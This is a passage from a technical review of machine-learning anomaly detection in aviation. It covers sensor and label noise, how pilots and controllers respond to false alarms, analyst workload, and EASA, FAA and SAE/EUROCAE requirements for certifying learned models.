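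The distance threshold is the one that maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. This index gives the two error rates equal weight and ignores how common new aircraft types are. It could be a poor choice where nearly all aircraft are known types, because most "novel" alarms might then be false.

Noise could make this worse by making a familiar aircraft look less like the known examples. Saeed and colleagues describe known types as friendly and novel ones as hostile, so a blurred image of a friendly aircraft could be dangerously mistaken for a hostile one. It would be safer to treat "novel" as "unidentified" until other evidence is available.

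### Wrong labels

Sensor noise changes the data a model receives. Better sensors and training on noisy data do not correct label noise, which means errors in the answers that researchers count as correct.

Saeed and colleagues found many labelling problems in MTARSI, a widely used set of satellite images of aircraft. For example, the class "Boeing" included Airbus aircraft, and the class for the DC-4, an old propeller airliner, included C-130 military transports and P-3C patrol aircraft. Pilots and satellite-image analysts helped them correct the set.

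Wrong labels can make reported accuracy too low or too high. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 of which show a P-3C labelled as a DC-4. A perfect recogniser would score 90%, because its 100 correct P-3C answers would count as errors. A model trained on the same mistake could score 100% while misidentifying every P-3C. Random labelling errors are harder to learn, so they usually lower the score.

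Researchers have reported up to 99% accuracy on the original MTARSI images, a result Saeed and colleagues call a "false promise". Their own system had an F1 score of 0.861 for aircraft type. The method and the metric changed along with the labels, so the difference between these scores does not show the effect of cleaning the labels. Measuring that effect would require testing the same model against both the old and the corrected labels.

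Raghavan and colleagues also could not estimate how many of the AVID labels are wrong, because the labels come from an earlier competition and no complete record exists of how people assigned or checked them.

### How real sensor errors differ from added noise

Gaussian noise is easy to add and repeat, which makes it useful for comparing models. But researchers usually draw each error independently, while real errors are often correlated. A gust of wind affects a microphone for several seconds, and heat haze distorts a whole group of neighbouring pixels.

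Averaging reduces noise much less when the errors in the readings are correlated. The average of 50 readings has about one seventh of the error of a single reading if the errors are independent, but nearly half if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2. A system that combines many readings could therefore do well in a test with independent noise and much worse with a real sensor whose errors are correlated.

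Errors in different variables can also be linked. Aung and colleagues added separate noise to the drone's position and velocity, but a real tracker often has to estimate velocity from successive positions. At the simulation's rate of 100 samples a second, independent position errors of one centimetre would produce velocity errors of about 1.4 metres per second before any smoothing.

An aircraft's signal weakens with distance. In open air, doubling the distance cuts the sound's power to about a quarter, which lowers the SNR by 6 dB if the background noise stays the same. The drop from 24 dB to 6 dB in the drone experiment therefore matches the drop expected if the drone moved eight times farther away. A real drone at that distance would also sound different, because air absorbs high-pitched sound more than low-pitched sound. Adding noise to a recording made nearby does not reproduce that change.

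Sabziyan Varnousfaderani and colleagues simulated darkness by reducing the brightness of every pixel, and accuracy hardly changed. Dimming an image this way leaves most of its detail intact, whereas a real camera collects less light at night and produces a noisier picture. Rain can weaken several sensors at once, which would reduce the benefit of combining them. Raghavan and colleagues note that their seven corruptions do not cover the full range of atmospheric effects, heat-related image faults, compression or dirt on the lens.

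Recordings from the actual sensor, made at different ranges and in different weather, would give better evidence of how a model performs in use. Researchers would still need to avoid splitting recordings from the same flight between the training and test sets, and to report results separately for each aircraft type and set of conditions. They could then add noise to help explain the failures, for example by checking whether a model that confuses two types in rain also does so when only the SNR falls.

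## How pilots, controllers and analysts respond to false alarms

A detector improves safety only if people respond well to its alarms, and tests on recorded data cannot show whether they will. But pilots and controllers have used automatic alerts for decades, and researchers have studied how they react when many of them are unnecessary. Most of these alerting systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning, so the studies can show how people respond to alarms but not how accurate a learned detector would be.

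Researchers often distinguish false alerts from nuisance alerts. A false alert comes from an error, such as a wrong altitude reading. A nuisance alert is correct under the system's rules but doesn't help the person who receives it. An example is a terrain warning when the crew can see the hill and is well clear of it. Studies define the two terms differently, which makes the rates they report hard to compare.

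### Terrain warnings

A ground proximity warning system tells the crew when the aircraft is descending too fast or getting too close to the ground. Australian crews reported 113 such warnings between April and December 1994, according to the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *The Operation of Ground Proximity Warning Systems (GPWS)* (1995). The crews classed 66 as nuisance warnings, 21 as technical faults and 26 as genuine. The investigators thought some of the warnings classed as nuisances were genuine, so the crews may have been too quick to dismiss them.

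Thirty-nine crews acted immediately and 51 took no action, mostly because they could see the terrain. The other 23 reports did not give the crew's reaction. The bureau concluded that crews tended to look before acting. The Flight Safety Foundation instead recommends that crews pull up at once, unless it is clear daylight and they can immediately confirm that the warning is false.

Honeywell's enhanced system adds a terrain database and can use GPS to locate the aircraft. AeroSafety World (2008) put the rate of unwanted alerts on aircraft equipped as recommended at less than one per 20,000 flights, or 50 per million. FlightGlobal reported a Honeywell analysis of 500,000 flights in 2005 that suggested as many as 60 warnings per million departures. The second figure includes genuine warnings, so comparing the two does not show the effect of better equipment.

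Darby (2012) describes stronger evidence in *À la Mode*, from more than 18 million flights. Of the alerts for closing too fast on terrain, 98% occurred on aircraft that had older software or lacked GPS or an improved altitude calculation. This suggests that the upgrades greatly reduced these alerts, but we cannot calculate by how much without knowing what share of the flights those aircraft made.

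Bad data cause false alarms in rule-based systems too. In the same records, 57% of alerts for unsafe terrain clearance were false, mainly because of wrong radio altitudes or failed switches on the landing gear or flaps. Older Boeing 747s had unusually frequent descent-rate alerts, which Honeywell attributed mostly to a noisy signal combined with the aircraft's fast approach speed.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority worried that unnecessary warnings would make pilots slower to respond. Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* describes the Authority's study of UK operators from April 2005 to March 2006, in which false and nuisance warnings were about seven times as frequent as genuine ones. Yet crews reacted well within the expected time to all 12 genuine warnings found in flight data. Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter, because even if crews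 were slow to react to 20% of genuine warnings, there would be a 7% chance of seeing 12 prompt reactions.

### Collision-avoidance advisories

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If it predicts a collision risk, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb, descend, or maintain or limit vertical speed.

Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 TCAS advisories from five busy US areas. About three quarters were probably due to normal, safe spacing between aircraft. For example, US procedures allow 500 feet of vertical separation between an airliner and a light aircraft flying by visual rules, but the TCAS alerting threshold is at least 600 feet, so the system was working as designed. In about 80% of the encounters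 with normal spacing, the advisory required little or no change to the flight path.

Engineers have since designed a replacement, ACAS Xa, which uses a table of advisories instead of hand-written rules. They optimised the table in advance against a probabilistic model of air traffic (IATA and EUROCONTROL, *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, 2022). EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, compared the two systems in simulations equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

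| Result in simulation | Current TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advisories | Baseline | About 60% fewer |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 97% | 85% |
| Safety benefit when pilots follow advisories | Baseline | 16–24% greater |

ACAS Xa gave no advisory in more of the very close encounters, but only when the aircraft were converging very slowly. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) found that these omissions did not reduce safety. A redesign can therefore cut unnecessary alarms sharply without reducing overall safety. But the simulated pilots responded in fixed ways, so the study could not show whether real pilots would take the rarer advisories more seriously.

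Pilots often fail to follow TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar data to check 1,176 advisories in European airspace. *What's Going On Up There?*, an article by Drozdowski and Michalski about the study, reports that crews followed 38% of the advisories. In 58% of cases, they flew in the opposite direction, responded too weakly or did not respond.

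The 38% figure probably makes pilots look worse than they are, because it appears to describe the aircraft's vertical speed after only eight seconds. The standard allows a pilot five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so even a correct response could fail the test. The results were markedly better after 12 seconds, but crews were still not flying almost a third of advisories correctly.

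*TCAS RA Survey* summarises a voluntary survey of 3,800 pilots that gives some reasons why crews do not follow advisories, which the radar study did not investigate. The survey estimated that crews do not follow about 11% of advisories. In 45% of those cases, the pilots had seen the other aircraft and relied on their own judgement. In another 15%, the advisory ended before the crew could respond. Pilots blamed a false or incorrect advisory in at most about 9% of cases. Years of unnecessary advisories may have made pilots readier to trust their eyes, but the survey did not test that.

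Relying on sight over a TCAS advisory can be dangerous. In November 2011, a Finnair Boeing 757 kept descending despite an advisory to climb, while its crew reported having the other aircraft in sight. The other crew had correctly followed an advisory to descend, which TCAS then had to reverse to a climb.

### Compliance and reliance

Human-factors researchers distinguish between compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, which is attending to other work while it is silent. In the simplest theory, false alarms reduce compliance because people learn that the alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong, and misses reduce reliance because people learn that something can be wrong when the alarm is silent.

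In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this theory on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials, and the student had to press a button when it did. Some students had no aid, and others had an alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

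| Aid | Failures with an alarm (of 40) | False alarms (of 40 normal trials) | Average response time when the alarm was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |

Students without an aid reacted in 0.91 seconds on comparable trials, faster than students with the false-alarm-prone aid. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid still agreed with 93% of its correct alarms, apparently after checking the gauge, but they also wrongly accepted 35% of its false alarms. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid knew its alarms were always right and responded at once.

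Both false alarms and misses made students rely less on the aid. Their average tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, compared with about 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error before any failure or false alarm occurred in the trial, so the students were not yet responding to one. They were watching the gauge when they could have left it to the aid.

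False alarms harmed reliance as well as compliance, so the theory is only half right. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may reduce trust in the whole system more than misses do, because people notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to controlling an aircraft while a display warned them of conflicting traffic. As false alerts increased, the pilots complied less with the alerts but did better on the flying task, possibly because those who stopped reacting to the alerts had more attention left for flying.

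These experiments do not show that designers should always prefer misses to false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, but failures occurred about once a minute and the students knew the aid would miss many. A crew that might go months without a dangerous approach would have much less reason to keep checking, and a missed event could do far more harm than a slow button press in an experiment.

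### Controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

The "cry wolf" effect is a loss of compliance caused by repeated false alarms. Air traffic control is a good place to look for this effect because controllers receive many unnecessary conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may soon be too close together.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings of aircraft flying too low at 22 US facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts in en-route airspace and 44% of those near airports. They did not respond to 91% and 61% of the low-altitude warnings, respectively.

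None of the ignored alerts led to an operational error or deviation, so the lack of response may not have been a cry-wolf effect. In 67% of the conflicts that controllers responded to, they had acted before the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of the conflict alerts were unnecessary or a nuisance, and warned that so many could desensitise controllers.

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested for that effect directly by examining radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the response took and whether the aircraft lost their required separation.

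Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded to fewer true ones or responded later, as would be expected if they were learning to ignore alerts. Losses of separation were also no more common at those facilities. The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent, and that controllers often dealt with a conflict before the alert.

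This is better evidence about working professionals than an experiment on students, but with only five facilities to compare, a modest effect would be easy to miss. The facilities may also have differed in traffic or experience in ways that hid an effect. Most importantly, controllers watch the same aircraft on radar and can often see a conflict developing without the alert. People using a detector that flags subtle combinations of speed, pitch and engine power would have much less chance of noticing the problem before the alert.

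False-alert rates can also be far above 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace to be false. The two true alerts in 11 months were too few to tell from controllers' responses whether they had begun to ignore real ones.

### The analyst's workload

An analyst who reviews flights afterwards has more time than a pilot or controller, but usually did not see the event and has to reconstruct it. IATA and EUROCONTROL describe how to do this for a TCAS advisory. The analyst checks whether the crew filed a safety report, then uses the flight data to check whether they responded in time and at the required vertical speed. If the case needs follow-up, a safety manager may go through an animation of the flight with both pilots. If the crew filed no report,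 the first contact with them usually has to go through the programme's gatekeeper.

An analyst would probably take longer to assess an alarm from an autoencoder than a TCAS advisory, because the analyst must first work out what was unusual. A TCAS advisory identifies the kind of event, and IATA and EUROCONTROL provide a spreadsheet tool for grading the response to it.

Suppose an airline with 1,600 flights a day uses a detector with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. In a 30-day month it has 48,000 flights, and 1% of them, or 480, have an unstable approach. The detector raises 384 correct alarms and about 950 false ones. If an analyst needs 30 minutes for a real event and 10 minutes to dismiss a false alarm, the monthly workload is:

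(384 × 30 + 950 × 10) / 60 ≈ 350 hours

An analyst with 120 hours a month to review alarms could review only about a third of them. If the analyst picked alarms at random, the airline would find about 132 of the 480 events, so its effective recall would be 27% instead of 80%. Reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first should find more events, provided that high-scoring alarms are more likely to be real.

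Cutting the time to dismiss a false alarm from 10 minutes to 2 would save about 127 hours a month. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.4% would save the same amount. An explanation showing which variables were unusual, and when, might save some of this time.

Displaying a likely cause beside an alarm might also lead an analyst to accept the first plausible explanation. In the Barcelona study described earlier, researchers attributed a fast descent mainly to a tailwind that could account for only a small part of it. A detector that displayed "tailwind" beside the alarm could encourage the same mistake across hundreds of flights.

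The review times in this example are assumptions because we have no measurements of how long analysts take to review alarms from learned detectors. We also have no evidence on whether explanations make those analysts more accurate or only faster and more confident. The studies of pilots and controllers cannot fill these gaps. An analyst who begins to dismiss alarms too quickly cannot discover the mistake by seeing a hill outside the window, as a pilot might, or aircraft on a radar screen, as a controller might, and the airline may never learn which real events the analyst rejected.

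## What regulators and standards ask of machine learning in aviation

Before anyone can use safety-related software on an airliner, its maker has to show a regulator that the software works as intended. The established method starts from detailed written requirements, which a learned model mostly lacks, so European and US authorities are working out what other evidence to ask for. Most of their work concerns equipment on aircraft and in air traffic control, but Europe's proposals could also affect a detector that an airline runs on the ground.

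### Why tracing code to requirements is not enough

In conventional software assurance, engineers write down what the software must do, link each part of the code to a requirement and test every requirement. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. The late-flap rule described earlier suits this method well. A reviewer can point to the lines that check the height and the flaps. Four tests, at 490 and 510 feet with the flaps set and not set, cover every combination of the two conditions.

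The code that runs an autoencoder is also fairly easy to test, because it mostly multiplies and adds numbers. But the weights the model learned in training determine which flights raise an alarm, and nobody can identify the weight that detects late flaps. Structural coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input uses every neuron to some degree, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. The autoencoder that found only 5% of high-speed approaches could have the same coverage as a perfect detector.

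A requirement such as "Flag every approach that an experienced pilot would consider unsafe" is too vague to test directly, so the training data largely take the place of a detailed specification. If the data contain no approaches in strong crosswinds, the specification doesn't cover them.

Conventional methods still matter for the software around the model, since a mistake in the scaling code could make every score wrong. Engineers also have to check that the model behaves the same after they move it from the training computers to a smaller one on an aircraft, because a tiny rounding difference can push a score across the threshold.

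### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. The table gives the four levels that EASA (2026) describes in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The examples are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Software that sorts stored flight files by aircraft type |
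| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | A detector that gives an FDM analyst a list of unusual approaches |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | A system that starts a go-around unless the pilot cancels it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A drone that avoids other aircraft by itself |

A cockpit warning about an unstable approach would also be Level 1 because the pilot still decides what to do. Its errors could be far more dangerous than those of a monthly review, so the level alone cannot determine how much evidence to require. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, EASA describes safety impact as an additional criterion.

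Aviation engineers grade equipment by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine learning in components graded A or B. If a safety assessment gave a machine-learning detector in the cockpit either grade, its maker could not get it approved for now.

### Operational domain and ODD

An operational domain is the full range of conditions in which a product should work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the part of that range assigned to one component, such as a learned model. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe the ODD with three kinds of parameter: environmental, such as wind; operational, such as altitude; and system health, such as whether a sensor has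 failed.

They give the example of a take-off system meant for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the designers must either exclude them or raise the speed limit. Too few take-offs happen below sea level to train a model, so the designers restrict the model to sea level and above, and other parts of the system have to handle take-offs from lower altitudes.

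Kaakai and colleagues also classify data by where they fall relative to the ODD. The next table applies these categories to a hypothetical approach detector whose ODD covers airports from sea level to 5,000 feet and headwinds of up to 30 knots.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | Airport at 1,000 feet, 10-knot headwind |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Airport at 5,000 feet, 10-knot headwind |
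| Corner case | Parameters at their limits together | Airport at 5,000 feet, 30-knot headwind |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Airport at 7,000 feet |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside because of a data error | Airport at 7,000 feet, stored in metres and read as 2,134 feet |
| Novelty | Inside as described, but outside if the description had been complete | A 5.5-degree approach to an airport at sea level |

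Novelties are particularly difficult because the operator has no warning that the model is working outside the conditions it was trained on. At 120 knots, an aircraft on a 5.5-degree path descends at about 1,170 feet per minute, compared with about 640 on a three-degree path. A detector trained only on three-degree approaches might flag every such landing, although they all met the stated limits on airport height and wind. Adding the path angle to the ODD would reveal the problem.

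An anomaly detector's ODD also needs to include the unsafe flights the detector is meant to find. If the designers limited the ODD to normal approach speeds, an aircraft flying dangerously fast would be outside it, and they could blame a missed detection on improper use. It would be better to define the ODD by aircraft type, airport, weather and recording equipment, without excluding unsafe flying.

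### Data management and learning assurance

EASA proposes requiring organisations to show that their training, validation and test data represent the conditions in the operational domain. They would also have to trace where the data came from, control their quality and keep the datasets independent. It would be hard to show independence in the Detroit study described earlier, because one detector helped to choose both the training and test flights.

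The data used to train an FDM detector also record how particular crews flew. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that such data should be used only with pilots' collective consent and never to punish them.

Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process. It is meant to give adequate confidence that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, works on new data and is robust. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA adds a second cycle of data management, training and checking to the usual cycle of design and verification. Engineers must also keep enough records to trace each version of the model back to its data and training run.

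One objective asks for a quantified guarantee about performance on new data. EASA does not prescribe a formula, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, gives a simple example:

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of independent test cases, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. NASA's test of RESAD used 6,105 approaches, which gives an added margin of 1.6 percentage points when δ is 5%. But only about 195 of those approaches had late flaps, so the margin for the miss rate is 8.8 points. A detector that missed 15% of them could have a true miss rate of up to about 24%.

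The bound holds only if nobody used the test flights to tune the model and future flights come from the same population as the test flights. Templin's take-off models did much worse on a second set of flights, and no margin calculated from the first set would have predicted that.

Other objectives concern stability and robustness. Engineers have to analyse whether small changes in the training data greatly change the model, and whether small changes in the input greatly change its output. They also have to test the model in adverse conditions, which for a recognition model would include the kinds of sensor noise described earlier.

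### Explanations and monitoring in service

EASA distinguishes between explanations for developers and investigators and explanations for users. An engineer investigating why a model missed an event may need its internal values and training history. An analyst needs timely information about which part of the approach looked unusual. EASA also expects the system to record data for monitoring and accident investigation. If nobody can fully explain a model's logic, its developers should add other safety measures.

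After deployment, the operator would have to define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations. One cause could be drift, a change over time in the data the model receives, for example after the airline adopts a new approach procedure.

The proposed rules would not allow a safety-related model to learn while in use. An operator could still retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. Repeating that process could be a burden for methods like the spacecraft detector described earlier, which retrains every month. The detector's threshold also adjusts automatically, which a regulator might consider a form of learning while in use.

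### Guidance, proposals and law

EASA's framework is spread over several texts with different legal status.

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed rules for Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Draft guidance that adds Level 3 |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding law, with obligations that apply in stages |

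EASA warns that Issue 2 "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The document sets out objectives and some expected ways of meeting them. Its worked examples include camera-based landing guidance, automatic taxiing and corrosion inspections, but none is about FDM.

EASA said in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product. A manufacturer could therefore have to meet an objective from this guidance before any general rule required it.

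Proposed Issue 3 also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or knowledge. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, a draft published for public comment, so it is not yet binding. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

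That second proposal could affect FDM. EASA's plan for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists aircraft operators among those affected and the EU's Air Operations regulation among the regulations EASA intends to amend. That regulation contains the existing duty to run an FDM programme. EASA does not say in the plan that it will change this duty, so an airline cannot yet tell what the new rules would require of a machine-learning detector.

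### Tools whose outputs someone checks

Organisations also use AI as a tool, for instance to search data or prepare documents. Tool qualification is the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for its purpose. In the September paper, EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an unverified output in a safety-related activity, EASA proposes that the tool be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

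FDM may not qualify for the exemption even though an analyst reviews every alarm, because a detector also produces an output for each flight it does not flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 approaches, an analyst who checked all 65 alarms would leave the other 935 results unchecked, including the four missed events.

Whether those unchecked results matter depends on how the airline uses them. If it adds the detector to its existing exceedance rules and keeps reviewing everything it reviewed before, a miss leaves it no worse off than before. The case for requiring little or no qualification is then fairly strong. If the airline drops some of its rules or reviews fewer flights because of the detector, it is relying on the absence of an alarm.

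An airline can also rely on the absence of alarms without realising it. Suppose it has 480 unstable approaches every month, and drift lowers the detector's recall from 80% to 60%. Analysts check every alarm correctly, but the number of confirmed events falls from 384 to 288. This looks like a 25% improvement to the safety manager, although the flying has not changed.

Exceedance rules can provide an independent check for late flaps, but not for unknown hazards. Checking a random sample of unflagged flights would help but would not be full verification. EASA's paper does not apply the principle to FDM, so it is unclear how strictly an authority would read "fully". Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024–2027.

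### The MLEAP project

From May 2022 to May 2024, the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives, with €1.475 million from the EU. Its members were the French testing laboratory LNE, the consultancy Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis. EASA (2024) published their closing slides with a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily the agency's.

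The researchers found that developers often do not address the completeness and representativeness of their data, and that few tools exist for doing so. They also described the balance between representativeness and diversity as delicate. For landing approaches, a representative dataset would have the airline's true proportion of unstable approaches, perhaps 1%, while a more diverse one would include extra examples of rare events. The representative dataset is better for estimating precision, and the more diverse one gives more cases for measuring recall.

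One of the project's test cases, a system that transcribes air traffic control speech, shows why the amount of data is a poor guide to how well it covers the requirements. The system had to handle French and Chinese accents, but of the five datasets listed in the slides, only Airbus's own 150 hours of recordings include Chinese accents. Adding the other four, about 34 hours in total, would make the dataset larger without improving its coverage of Chinese accents.

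The second test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers divided the ODD into smaller regions to suit 45 separate model elements. This can simplify each model's task, but engineers also have to check what happens when an aircraft crosses from one region to another.

The project aimed to obtain guarantees on generalisation that account for both the quality and the amount of data. For robustness, the researchers considered three families of methods. An empirical test might add noise to recorded landing approaches and count how many results change. A statistical method would estimate how often such changes occur, with a margin of error. A formal method could prove that no airspeed error of up to 2 knots would change the result for a particular landing approach, but not that the original result was right.

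Unlike most anomaly detectors, the neural networks in ACAS Xu must behave like an existing reference system based on tables of advisories, so engineers can compare the two on any input. In the third test case, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs, an inspector can also check the answers on the aircraft. Nobody has a reference table of every unsafe way to fly an approach, so methods that work in these cases may not transfer to FDM.

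### The joint industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee is drafting a standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Regulators could accept it as a way to show compliance, as the FAA and EASA already do with DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

The standard is behind schedule. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, gave a target date of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example applications are due in mid-2027, so early users may have to interpret the standard without them.

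The first issue will cover aircraft and air traffic systems up to grade C. It will allow only supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, and only models that stop learning before use. Most of the detectors in this reference learn without labels, so they would be outside its scope even if someone installed them in a cockpit. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that NPA 2025-07 does cover unsupervised learning. The developer of an autoencoder could therefore face European requirements without an industry standard for meeting them.

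According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the draft will arrive too late to support the new European rules, while the FAA thinks it focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA's concern seems well founded for anomaly detection, because a carefully documented process can still produce a poor detector.

### The US approach

The FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) starts from the principle that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The agency wants to work within existing processes where possible and begin with functions whose failure would do little harm.

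The FAA's roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning systems "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance". The first approvals will therefore be for learned systems, similar to those the European proposals would allow.

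The best-documented project is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. The function has grade D, the lowest with any safety effect, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in an "issue paper" how the company could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can work for machine learning. Cofer works for Collins. The project is also an easier case than detecting unknown hazards, because the conventional calculation gives the network correct answers to match.

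The FAA has also described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements:

- how closely the model's output matches the expected output, which the FAA calls precision
- its behaviour inside and outside the ODD
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its output
- its sensitivity to changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

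An autoencoder's expected output is the flight it received, so "precision" in the FAA's sense measures how closely the model reconstructs that flight, not the share of its alarms that are real. A model could reconstruct flights very precisely and still raise mostly false alarms, or reconstruct dangerous flights so well that it raised no alarms. An applicant would have to set requirements for the alarms as well as for the reconstruction.

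### Proportionate requirements and missing methods

EASA argues that assurance effort should match both the risk and how much people rely on the system. This makes practical sense in FDM because an airline that needed cockpit-grade evidence before it could run a detector alongside its existing rules would probably do without one. It might then miss problems like the engine fault that hybrid LOF flagged and conventional monitoring did not. Low-risk use would also give regulators experience before anyone proposed a more critical system.

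The European Cockpit Association wants AI on aircraft and in air traffic control, maintenance and other safety systems to meet the same standards as any other system. This is compatible with proportionality, since existing standards are already less strict for less critical equipment. The association's objection to "black box" systems is harder to satisfy, because it considers a system unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how it reaches its outputs. EASA would accept a partly unexplained model with other safeguards.

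A more basic criticism is that many of the objectives lack agreed methods. Werner, Christensen and colleagues note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA makes the operational domain and ODD central to learning assurance but gives no further guidance on either. A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

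Even a light requirement needs some way to tell whether an applicant has met it, so proportionality does not solve this problem. Suppose two airlines must show that their training data are representative. One shows that every airport it serves appears in the data, although some have only three landings. The other matches each airport's share of the data to that airport's share of its scheduled flights, which leaves out the airports it rarely visits. Both could reasonably claim to have met the objective, and an inspector would have no agreed measure for judging their claims.

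## What evidence an approach anomaly detector would need

European and US authorities have described much of what they want developers to show, but not how to show it, so a worked example may help. Suppose an airline with 1,600 flights a day wants to run a learned detector on its landing approaches and send the alarms to its FDM analysts. Later, someone proposes putting the same detector in the cockpit. The airline, its limits and the plan are invented, and no regulator has endorsed them. The methods come from published work, some of it from medicine and other fields outside aviation.

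### Purpose, events and ODD

Werner and colleagues recommend first describing who will use the system, what they will use it for, and scenarios outside its designed operating conditions. A short description of this detector could be: "After each flight, the software scores the last 160 seconds before touchdown or go-around. An analyst reviews the unusual approaches. The airline keeps all its exceedance rules. If a recording is unsuitable, the software lists the flight as 'not assessed'."

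To measure misses, the airline needs events it can find without the detector. The base rates in the table are invented, but the first four total 1% of approaches, which is within the range reported for unstable approaches.

| Event | Definition | Share of approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | More than 20 knots above VREF below 1,000 feet | 0.5% |
| Too high | More than one dot above the glide slope below 1,000 feet | 0.25% |
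| Late flaps | Flaps not in landing position at 500 feet | 0.2% |
| Too slow | Below VREF for three seconds | 0.05% |
| Misaligned | Lined up with the wrong runway or a taxiway at 500 feet | 1 in 50,000 |

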